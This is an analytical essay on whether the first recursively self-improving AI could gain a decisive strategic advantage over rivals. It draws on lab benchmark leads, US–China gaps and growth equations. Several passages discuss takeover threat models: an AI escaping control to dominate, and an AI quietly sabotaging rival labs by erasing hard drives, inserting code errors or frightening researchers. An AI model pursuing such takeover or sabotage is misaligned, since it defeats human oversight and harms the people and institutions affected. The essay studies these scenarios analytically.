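# Would the first self-improving AI be far enough ahead to defeat its rivals without open war?

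## The claim and the assumptions it needs

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research better. Many writers on the future of AI expect the first project that gets this loop running to pull away from the others, and some expect it to get far enough ahead to stop every rival without anything people would recognise as a war. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) describe this view in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* in order to question it. As they describe it, self-improvement accelerates, so the gap between rivals grows, and the first superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) can defeat the rest by "minimally invasive actions". They add that most authors would not call this military action, because nobody would perceive any harm and the AI would use no ordinary military hardware.

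Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI with goals covering the whole planet will seek weapons. They think other writers missed this because those writers assumed the AI would win effortlessly. They say such a victory depends on the speed of self-improvement, the gap between research teams, and the "environmental level of AI" (or "AI environment"), which means roughly how able and how numerous the AI systems outside the leading project are. If these factors don't favor the leading AI enough, several AIs of similar power may exist at once, and the smaller difference in power could make the conflict more violent.

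The belief now matters politically. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a widespread idea that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people) could dominate the world, and they quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also cite doubters, including the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent. Rendall et al. themselves worry that the mere possibility of such a victory could set off an arms race, whether or not anyone could win it.

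### Terms

People use "lead" to mean both a length of time and a difference in ability, and switching between the two meanings causes a lot of confusion. The definitions below separate them. The "leader" is the project that is ahead, and a "follower" is any project behind it.

- *Recursive self-improvement* is the loop described above, and people may still do part of the work. An AI that writes the training code for its successor, which then writes better training code for the next model, is in such a loop.
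- *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If AI matched human researchers in January and had left them far behind by June, the takeoff lasted about five months.
- *Time lead* is how long the follower needs to reach the level the leader has now. A laboratory that will need until December to do what its rival can do in September is three months behind.
- *Capability ratio* is the leader's capability divided by the follower's at the same moment, on a stated measure. If the measure is research problems solved per week, and the leader solves forty while the follower solves ten, the ratio is 4.
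- *Decisive strategic advantage* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a technological and other advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb in the late 1940s is the usual comparison, though people dispute whether it was large enough.
- The *winner-take-all assumption* is that whoever is first gains everything and later arrivals gain nothing. A patent works like this. The market for telephones does not, since the second company to make one can still sell it.

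Decisive strategic advantage is the hardest of these to apply. Bostrom ties it to a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale finds this too vague to test and proposes a narrower standard. An actor has the advantage if it can, on its own, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than it has, while continuing to develop its own. The actor must also plausibly have the political will to do so. A weapon that would kill 99% of humanity might count as an advantage for a terrorist group but not for a democracy, which would never use it.

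Pimpale's test of halting everyone else is an improvement because we can check a proposed method against it. Including the will to dominate in the definition seems less helpful. Bostrom treats the ability to dominate and the decision to do it as separate questions, which makes it easier to see which of the two a scenario's outcome depends on.

### How the claim came together

People tend to read more into the early statements than they contain. In 1951, Alan Turing expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long, as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas. The statistician I. J. Good gave the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is one such activity,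 it could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. But Good compares the machine only with people, so his argument doesn't establish how far ahead the first one would be of another built a month later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, added the argument that an AI might become more intelligent extremely fast, since a smarter AI is also better at rewriting its own cognitive functions. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that its intelligence might jump hugely after passing a threshold, much as the reaction in a nuclear pile does when it goes critical. He also strongly influenced ideas about how an AI could win without open war. Turchin and Denkenberger trace the idea of a superintelligence that exists on the internet and manipulates the outside world through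 nanotechnology to the same chapter.

People already disagreed about whether one project could do this alone. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which improves its own tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and comes out when it is ready to "take over the world". Hanson doubted that real projects behave like this. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices; getting many details right mattered more. If he is right, there is no single insight that one team could find and the others lack. Yudkowsky later discussed the same issue in a section of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) on local versus distributed intelligence explosions.

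Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) develops the comparison between projects into a two-step argument. The first step concerns speed. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of his fourth chapter, the AI itself at some point does much of the work of improving it, and Bostrom calls this point the crossover. Smarter machines are better at this work, so each improvement helps produce the next, while the difficulty of further progress probably falls. He concludes that a fast takeoff (minutes to days) or a medium one is likely, but he cannot rule out a slow one (decades or longer). The summary calls this one of the most controversial arguments in the book, and its writer did not find it convincing.

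The next step is from a fast takeoff to a single winner. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarises the argument of Bostrom's fifth chapter, which is that a project gets a decisive strategic advantage if its capability is far enough ahead of everyone else's, and that a faster takeoff widens the gap. Bostrom finds that leading projects in past technology races were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. How much such a lead matters depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If the leader is three months ahead and the takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes before the follower starts. If the takeoff lasts ten years, three months is one fortieth of it, and many projects will be taking off together.

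Bostrom thinks the leader may come out decisively ahead even in an intermediate case, where the follower begins its own takeoff before the leader's is over. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the follower stays exactly three months behind and capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. The core of the case for a single winner is that the same delay produces a much larger capability ratio when growth is faster. The arithmetic is sound, but capability may never double that fast, and 8,000 times as much of the chosen measure may not amount to 8,000 times as much power over anybody.

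Grace lists other things that Bostrom thinks affect the gap, such as the spread of ideas, regulation or seizure of the winnings, and how easy it is to stay ahead once far enough ahead. So Bostrom's position is more conditional than the claim that the first AI is bound to be infinitely stronger than its rivals.

Pimpale points out that Yudkowsky and others at first expected AI to come from explicit programming, with no lengthy training, so a new version might take very little time to make. Large language models need long training runs, and Pimpale expects a takeoff based on them to last months to years. Several projects could then be improving rapidly at once, with none of them massively ahead. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Toby Ord, 2026) shows that the most explosive kind of growth is harder to get than recent models of it suggest.

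Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepts the critics' gradual takeoff but argues that one project might still win. He thinks a great power with a thirty-year lead during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world. If the future resembles that period at ten to a hundred times the pace, the equivalent lead would be 0.3 to 3 years, which is not unusual for a technology project. He put the chance that some project or AI gains the ability to win a decisive advantage, even in this gradual future, at 30% or more. He describes the essay as an argument by analogy to historical cases, and it relies on the judgement that military advantage would speed up in step with everything else. Still, it shows that a slow takeoff would not by itself refute the claim.

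### Who wins, and against whom

The claim that the first AI will defeat its rivals doesn't specify who would win. The winner might be a company, as in Hanson's story, or a state. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The Free World Must Prevail*, expects superintelligence to give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and is thinking of the United States and China. The winner might also be the AI, acting for itself. Rendall and colleagues stress this possibility because an AI that escaped control could end up at the top of the hierarchy its makers had hoped to head. Kokotajlo thinks an AI with its own goals might take over, while people who controlled their AI might have the power to take over but choose not to.

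The rivals also differ. A rival laboratory has computers, code and staff but no army. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine an AI stopping one by erasing its hard drives, inserting errors into its code or frightening its researchers with late-night telephone calls. A rival state may have nuclear weapons, spies and the legal power to seize companies. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that fighting a rival AI could be much harder than disarming a state, which is why an AI would want to stop other teams early.

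The claim can hold for one pair of rivals and fail for another. A company whose AI is a year ahead might ruin a competitor quietly, perhaps by outselling it. It would be in a much worse position against a nuclear-armed government, and it would also have to consider its own government. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in Grace's reading group, thought it significantly more likely that an economically dominant firm would lose its assets to force than that it would start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. A state does not face that danger at home, but it and any rival state are armed and watch each other closely. An AI acting for itself also starts out with its owners as opponents, and they can switch it off.

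Pimpale draws a related distinction between capabilities that work in public and those that work only in secret. A state can announce a powerful weapon and get its way by threat alone. A private laboratory with a hidden swarm of armed drones loses its advantage once the government finds out, so it has a special need for secrecy and can gain from the swarm only by using it. Secrecy in this case does not lead to a bloodless result.

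The claim also assumes that the winner is a single actor. Grace notes that copies of one AI might together be worth more than all the rest of humanity's efforts and still give nobody a decisive advantage, because different owners would control different copies. Most technologies have ended up spread among many owners in this way. A company that licenses its best model to half the world's businesses sells a very successful product but has relatively little control over what the copies do.

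### The chain of assumptions

Put together, the claim needs six things to be true of the same leader and the same rivals.

1. A lead exists. When the first project gets its self-improvement loop running, the next is some meaningful distance behind.
2. The lead grows. Turchin and Denkenberger set Bostrom, who expects the distance to increase because further improvement gets easier, against the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that progress in intelligence may follow a logarithmic law, in which case the later AI catches up.
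3. The lead does not leak away through spies, departing staff, publications or products that competitors can copy. Leaks need not be fatal to a lead. As Kokotajlo observes, the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.
4. The leader outweighs all other AI combined. Beating the second-best system is not enough if the rest of the world can pool its efforts. Christiano's objection in Grace's summary applies here: a small group with better technology normally still does research more slowly than everybody else together, so anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain what makes it unusual.
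5. The leader can turn its superiority into a quiet defeat of the others. Pimpale reports the critics' reply that a "wonderweapon" may take electricity, physical experiments and time as well as intelligence, and that even a strong one may not prevent retaliation.
6. Rivals do not answer with force first. A state that believes it is about to lose everything has a strong reason to sabotage or bomb the leading project while it still can, and the computing centres that such projects depend on are vulnerable to both.

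Turchin and Denkenberger's conditions cover whether a lead exists, whether it grows, and how large it is relative to the rest of the AI environment. Three other conditions need separate treatment: whether the leader's advances leak, whether it has the means to defeat its rivals without open war, and how those rivals respond. A leader could meet every other condition and still fail because of any one of these.

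The whole argument can be improbable even if each of its six steps is plausible. Someone who gives each step a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 26%. At 90% per step, the result is 53%. These figures are only illustrative, and each probability has to assume the earlier steps hold because the steps are not independent. For example, a takeoff that is over in a week leaves spies little time to steal anything and generals little time to react, so someone confident of extreme speed can reasonably be more confident of the later steps too. The calculation also covers only one route to the conclusion. Another is a lead so large at the start that it would not have to grow.

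Doubting the chain also gives no reason to think AI is safe. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence would be lethal whether it arrives quickly or slowly, and whether or not any AI learns to improve itself recursively. The claim examined here is about one project defeating its rivals rather than AI defeating humans, so it could be false even if things go very badly.

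### "First" does not mean "far ahead"

The most common error in discussions of the claim is to show that some project will be first and then assume it will be far ahead, when it could be first by a narrow margin. "First" is also ambiguous. One project may be the first to match human researchers, another the first to let its AI run the research loop, and a third the first to reach superintelligence. Turchin and Denkenberger describe how the order could become unclear. A team that learns of a rival's self-improving AI may rush its own AI into the research loop before it is ready, so that two takeoffs are under way at almost the same time.

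Their example of a close race is the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their patent papers within two hours of each other, and a long court fight followed. Two hours could matter so much only because patent law gives the patent to a single claimant. No such rule applies to AI, where a project two hours behind would have nearly everything the leader has. The atomic bomb is an example of a long lead. The United States had it four years before the Soviet Union, and some senior officers wanted to use that time to wage a preventive war. According to Pimpale, the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise.

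## Measuring how far apart the projects start

There are two ways to estimate how far ahead the first project will be when its self-improvement loop starts. One is to treat the competing projects' finishing dates as random and calculate the typical gap between the earliest two. The other is to measure how far apart the projects are today and assume the gap will stay similar. Both methods are crude, but they have different sources of error, so it is worth using both.

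### Arrival times

Turchin and Denkenberger estimate the gap statistically. They imagine 1,000 teams whose dates of success fall at random within one year, and they put the median time between the first and second AI at around eight hours. They don't show their calculation, but the mean is easy to work out. A thousand random dates divide the year into 1,001 intervals, all with the same expected length, so the mean gap is 1/1,001 of a year, or 8.75 hours. In general, if n teams finish at random within a period T, the mean gap between the first and the second is T/(n + 1).

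The median is lower. The wait for the first arrival exceeds a time d only if all n teams finish after d, which has probability (1 − d/T)^n. The gap between the first and second arrivals has the same distribution, and setting this probability to one half gives a median of about 6 hours. So "around eight hours" describes the mean better than the median. The error doesn't harm the argument, but the gap varies widely, with an 11% chance of being under an hour and a 6% chance of being over a day.

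The choice of 1,000 teams matters far more. Turchin and Denkenberger say that most of the world's AI teams work on narrow applications, not general intelligence. If only five teams are in the race and they finish at random times within 36 months, the mean gap is 36/6, or 6 months, and the median is 4.7 months. The chance of a gap under one month is about 13%, and so is the chance of a gap over a year. Changing two inputs that nobody knows well has raised the estimated lead from hours to months.

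The formula also assumes that the teams' finishing dates are independent. Real teams read the same papers, hire from the same pool and buy similar chips. If all five are waiting for the same missing method, and each finishes at a random time within six months of its publication, then T is 6 months rather than 36 and the mean gap is one month, even if the method itself could appear at any time in a three-year period. Taking T from the spread of forecasts about when advanced AI will arrive would therefore be a mistake, because much of that spread is uncertainty that all the projects share, and shared uncertainty doesn't affect the gap between them.

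Another doubtful assumption is that a team is as likely to finish on the first day as on any later one. Very early success seems more likely to be rare. Suppose the chance of finishing starts at zero and rises steadily through the period. With five teams over 36 months, the mean gap between the first two hardly changes, going from 6 months to 6.7. With 1,000 teams over a year, it goes from 8.75 hours to about five days, because the first two finish early in the period, when few teams do. Adding teams also narrows the gap less. Quadrupling their number cuts it to a quarter if every finishing day is equally likely, but only to a half if the chance rises steadily from zero.

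I would not put much weight on any one of these numbers, but the method is useful for checking a scenario. Someone who expects a lead of a year has to assume few competitors, a long period and little sharing of methods.

### Leads between the leading companies

Measured leads between companies are short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models, including Claude 3 Opus, held the top place, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

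Epoch measures how long a model stays in the lead by counting the days from its release to the release of the next model that scores higher. Any increase counts, even one well inside the margin of error, so some stays would be longer if Epoch required a significant difference. The rule can also hide a tie. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scores 161.29 in Epoch's table, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released 47 days later, scores 161.00. Under Epoch's rule GPT-5.5 Pro kept the lead, although the uncertainty on each score is several points.

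A bigger problem with using seven weeks as one company's lead over another is that a model often loses the top place to another from the same company. OpenAI's o1 displaced OpenAI's o1-mini. In 2025 the top place passed from o3-pro to GPT-5 and then to GPT-5 Pro, all from OpenAI, and Epoch's scores show no other company in front until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. OpenAI therefore led for more than five months, while the top model changed every few weeks. The lead between companies probably ranges from almost nothing to about half a year.

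### Open and closed models, China and the United States

Anyone can download and run the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. People can use closed models only through the developer or its partners. Most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and the strongest American models are closed. Measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones is therefore nearly the same as measuring how far China lags behind the United States.

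For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three months in an earlier study covering 2023 to October 2025. The test is generous because Epoch re-estimates all the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and counts the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months.

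Epoch also reports an average gap of 8 points and compares it with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same data therefore support a lag of four months if it is measured by when the difference becomes detectable, six months if by when the scores cross, and more than eight if by how long OpenAI took to cover the same distance. A quoted lag of "four months" is ambiguous unless the measure is given.

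In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates from its own hacking tests that leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The range reflects two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and it warns against applying either figure to skills other than hacking.

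CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it lagged the leading American models by about 8 months. CAISI used a method from the statistics of school examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each test problem has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the problem is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then identifies an earlier American model with about the same ability, which for DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5.

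DeepSeek's own benchmark results had put the model level with American models only about two months old. CAISI's figure of eight months is more believable, because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public. The difference is large enough to change one's view of the race, and it came almost entirely from the choice of tests. Epoch also notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and suggests that their developers may work harder to improve their scores on public ones.

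Later estimates are mostly a little shorter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier, and similar on hacking to Opus 4.6, as AISI also found. 80,000 Hours puts China's best models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported a forecast that the gap could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) take effect.

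Each of these lags is the age of the American model that the best Chinese or open model has just matched. Nobody can measure the leader's current lead in time until the follower reaches the leader's present level. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), for example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another composite index and matched a model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. The 3.4-month lag is little guide to how long open models will take to reach 60.

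AISI similarly warns that its figure of 4 to 7 months does not predict how soon an open model will repeat the jumps made by two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were among the largest it had seen in hacking ability. The Decoder reports that in a joint test by AISI and CAISI, a newer Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at hacking. The American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks. The best score in CAISI's July report was 57.2%. If the two sets of results are comparable, the leading models improved a lot while Moonshot was overtaking Z.ai.

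### Why the real lead may be larger

Evaluators can only score the models they have access to. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and selected partners were already using it to find and fix bugs before its public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counts around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations disclosed in June, more than three and a half times the record from before Mythos. Other causes could have contributed to the increase. Still, for some time a few organisations could use an ability that a comparison of released models would have missed.

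The true lead is the public gap between models of equal ability, plus the time the leader holds a new model before releasing it, minus the time the follower does, though this correction is hard to carry out. If the public gap is six months, the leader holds its model for four months and the follower for one, the true lead is 6 + 4 − 1, or nine months. If both hold their models for the same time, the public gap equals the true lead. Evidence that the leader has an unreleased model is therefore not enough to show that the public gap is too small, because the follower may have one too.

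The delay can also widen the lead. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers benefit from studying and copying released American models, and that they would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't. If so, a leader that keeps its best models private hides the size of its lead and also denies its follower this help.

Treating a release date as the date when a company first had the capability is probably the most common error in this area. OpenAI's o3 shows how much this can change the measured leads. Epoch's table dates o3's publication to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025. Epoch counts from release, which gives o1 a lead of 98 days. If we count o3 from publication, and assume it was already as good in December as it was in April, o1 led for three days and o3 led for nearly six months, until o3-pro came out in June 2025. The ranking of the longest leads since GPT-4 would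 then change considerably. This is the extreme case, because OpenAI may well have improved o3 between December and April.

Public scores also leave out how a company divides its computing power. Suppose two companies have a million chips each and products that score equally well on every benchmark. One uses 700,000 chips to serve customers, leaving 300,000 for research, while the other uses 400,000 and has 600,000 left. When AI begins to do the research, the second company's AI researchers will have twice as many chips for their experiments. The first company could quickly move chips to research by turning customers away, but this would be expensive. A company's total stock of chips may therefore be a better guide to its position at the start of the loop than the quality of its latest product.

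The American lead over China looks larger when measured by computing power. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, in addition to its lead of six and a half months in models. But that computing power belongs to several competing companies, so no single company has 16 times as much as all of China.

### Past technology races

Bostrom's list of strategically important technology races includes nuclear weapons, satellites and human spaceflight. The gap between the first country and the second varies widely.

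| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |

Two of these gaps depend on what counts as the same achievement. The Soviet device of 1953 was not a two-stage hydrogen bomb like the American one, and the Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb until November 1955, so the gap could be three years. The first American in space did not orbit the Earth, and the United States did not put anyone in orbit until ten months after Yuri Gagarin's flight. Likewise, whether a follower has matched the leader in AI depends on which abilities it is required to match.

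The fission bomb, the usual comparison for a decisive lead, is the outlier in the table. Even with its spies' help, the Soviet Union took about four years to catch up, longer than the roughly three years the Manhattan Project took to build the weapon. A company four years behind the leaders in late 2026 would not yet have GPT-4, and no serious competitor is that far behind. Measured AI leads range from a few weeks to nine months, which is much closer to the gap in the satellite race.

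That does not make these leads negligible. Kokotajlo estimated that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough in a fast-moving future. The measured American lead over China, about half a year, is near the bottom of that range. The typical stay at the top of Epoch's index, seven weeks or about 0.13 years, is below it.

A race can also be closer than it looks afterwards. Turchin and Denkenberger mention Luna 15, a Soviet probe meant to bring back a sample from the Moon. It launched three days before Apollo 11 and crashed while the American astronauts were on the surface. Turchin and Denkenberger mistakenly give the three days as the gap between the landing attempts. If the probe had worked, the Soviet Union might have claimed the first lunar sample, though this would hardly have been an equal achievement.

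People in a race can badly misjudge it. In 1957 the US Air Force used estimates of Soviet factory capacity to forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. The forecast was wrong, according to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, which relays an article from *Foreign Policy*. The Air Force had assumed that the Soviet Union would build as many missiles as it could. Judging a rival AI project by its number of chips or engineers could lead to the same mistake.

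### Points are not power

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026) put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A percentage gap in benchmark scores usually doesn't measure how much weaker one side is. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.2 scores about 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro, but by the same arithmetic, all the progress from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 was little more than a 25% improvement. The index has no natural zero, so ratios of its scores mean very little. Differences in points are more informative, and a difference in months is easier still to interpret.

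CAISI's scale is somewhat better in this respect because its points translate into odds. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about twelve times as high. If DeepSeek's model solves a problem half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

Even this is an average over very different tasks. On a set of competition mathematics problems, both models scored 96%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%. The capability ratio is 1 on the first and nearly 1.8 on the second. The software test is surely more relevant to a self-improvement loop, which consists largely of programming and experiments, but it is still very different from AI research and even more different from defeating a rival. Assessing power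 would require choosing a specific action the leader wants to take, such as breaking into a competitor's network, then measuring the leader's ability to do it and the competitor's ability to prevent it.

Policymakers have not settled how large a lead they want. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington wanted the United States to get further ahead of China so that it could slow down, but nobody Qian asked could say clearly how far ahead would be enough. Qian thinks the answer depends more on perceived threats than on benchmarks, and that many of those perceptions come from confusing China's ambitions with its achievements.

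## Calculating whether self-improvement widens the lead

Evaluators have measured leads of a few weeks to about nine months. Whether a lead of that size could become decisive depends on whether it grows or shrinks once AI does the research, and Turchin and Denkenberger found that other authors disagreed about which would happen.

A short calculation can determine whether self-improvement widens the lead under any assumed pattern of growth. In the simplest case, two projects have the same methods and resources, and one is a fixed time behind the other. The example below assumes a four-month lead, which is within the range of current estimates.

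### The growth equation

Toby Ord reviews the mathematics of self-improvement in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which appeared in August 2026. Recent models often come down to a single equation:

Rate of improvement = k × A^r

Here A is capability on some stated measure, k sets the overall pace, and r is the growth exponent. Doubling A multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^r, which is about 1.4 when r = 1/2, 2 when r = 1 and 4 when r = 2. Each doubling of capability therefore takes longer than the one before if r is below 1, the same time if r = 1, and less time if r is above 1.

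The equation does not include the date, so a follower with the same k and r that is now where the leader was four months ago will repeat the leader's progress four months later. The time lead therefore stays at four months whatever r is, even though acceleration widens the gap in capability. Descriptions of an intelligence explosion in which the follower drops "further and further behind" can be right about the capability ratio, but they are wrong about the time lead if the projects are equal.

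The follower is now where the leader was four months ago, so the capability ratio is the factor by which the leader has multiplied its capability in the past four months. The ratio rises if the leader's percentage growth rate is rising, stays constant if that rate is steady, and falls towards 1 if the rate is falling towards zero.

### Three results for a four-month lead

If r = 1/2 and capability starts from zero, capability is proportional to t², where t is the number of months since the leader started. The follower has had t − 4 months, so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is (t/(t − 4))². At month 12 the leader has 144 units of capability and the follower has 64, a ratio of 2.25. At month 36 they have 1,296 and 1,024, a ratio of 1.27. For any other r below 1, the power is 1/(1 − r) instead of 2, and the ratio still falls towards 1.

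With r = 1, capability grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(kt). The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is e^(4k), which does not depend on t. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower.

If r is above 1, the solution has a vertical asymptote, a date at which capability becomes infinite. For r = 2, the leader's capability is 1/(ks), where s is the number of months left before its asymptote. The follower reaches its own asymptote four months later, so its capability is 1/(k(s + 4)). The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is therefore (s + 4)/s, or 1 + 4/s, which grows without limit as s approaches zero.

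| Growth exponent | Ratio with a four-month lead | Early value | Later values |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1/2 | (t/(t − 4))² | 2.25 at month 12 | 1.27 at month 36 |
| r = 1, doubling every 4 months | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| r = 2 | 1 + 4/s | 1.33 at s = 12 | 5 at s = 1, 17 at s = 0.25 |

The early values show that a small gap can precede a runaway lead. A year before the asymptote, the project heading for that lead is only a third more capable than its rival, the smallest early gap in the table, so an observer comparing the two would probably call the race close. The ratio of their capabilities does not reach 2 until four months before the asymptote, and it is still only 5 with a month to go.

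Origin-of-life researchers use the same equation for molecules that copy themselves. *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* (Kamimura and Kaneko, 2017) summarises the standard results. An exponent below 1 leads to "survival of everyone", an exponent of 1 to survival of the fittest, and an exponent above 1 to survival of the first. In the last case, a molecule that is common at the start can keep out a rival that copies itself faster. *The monetary growth order* (2012) suggests that the genetic code may have been selected once and for all in this way.

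That closely resembles the winner-take-all assumption, but it depends on the total quantity of molecules in the vessel being fixed, so that one kind can grow only by crowding out the other. The AI calculation has no such constraint. Two AI projects compete for chips and customers, but one project's progress does not automatically reduce the other's capability. In the equation, the follower reaches its asymptote four months after the leader reaches its own. The follower loses for good only if the leader acts against it in the meantime.

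The research organisation Forethought, in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), applies the r = 2 equation to national economies. If two countries grow exponentially at the same rate and one is eight times as large, it stays eight times as large. With r = 2, the smaller country needs eight times as long to reach its asymptote. By the time the larger one is halfway to its own, it is 15 times as large, and at nine tenths of the way it is about 71 times as large. This eightfold gap in starting size is equivalent to a time lead seven times as long as the larger country takes to reach its asymptote. A few months' difference between AI projects is a much smaller head start. The calculation also assumes that each country grows only from its own output. Forethought drops this assumption when it considers trade and copying, and it is unsure whether the conclusion still holds with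 copying.

### Ratios, differences and scales

"The gap grows" can mean that either the difference or the ratio grows. With r = 1/2, the difference between the two projects rises from 80 units at month 12 to 272 at month 36, while the ratio falls from 2.25 to 1.27. Both Bostrom's supporters and his critics could cite this example. The ratio is usually more relevant to a contest, since an army of 1,300 has less of an edge over one of 1,000 than an army of 140 over one of 60. But the difference matters if the leader can do something dangerous with the surplus alone.

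The ratio also depends on the measure. Ord gives the example of chess, where Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, which means roughly exponentially in strength. Suppose an AI's strength doubles every four months and each doubling adds 100 points to its rating, starting from zero. A leader four months ahead of its follower is always twice as strong. But the leader has 300 points to the follower's 200 at month 12 and 900 to 800 at month 36, so the ratio of their ratings falls from 1.5 to about 1.13 while the ratio of their strengths stays at 2.

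An asymptote is harder to remove by changing the scale. If a quantity passes every finite level before a certain date, so does its logarithm. Ord shows that this holds for a wide class of measures, but it fails for those with a natural maximum. He compares the average time a system works before making a mistake, which can rise to infinity, with the percentage of answers it gets right, which stops at 100. If the leader is 17 times better on the first measure, it might make one mistake in 1,000 tasks while the follower makes one in about 59. On the second measure, they would score 99.9% and 98.3%. The leader's advantage could matter enormously in a long hacking operation, where one mistake exposes the attacker, but hardly at all in a short one.

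The lead in months stays at four on any of these scales.

### Adding a ceiling

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. He lists limits that might stop its growth, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the information in the available training data. Limitations in the AI that starts the process could stop growth sooner.

Suppose capability doubles every four months at first, with growth slowing smoothly as it nears a ceiling of 1,000 times the starting level. The leader is almost twice as capable as the follower for the first two years. At month 40 the leader is at 506 times the starting level and the follower at 339, a ratio of 1.5. At month 60 they are at 970 and 943, a ratio of 1.03. The follower is still four months behind, but four months of progress now adds little capability because both are close to the ceiling.

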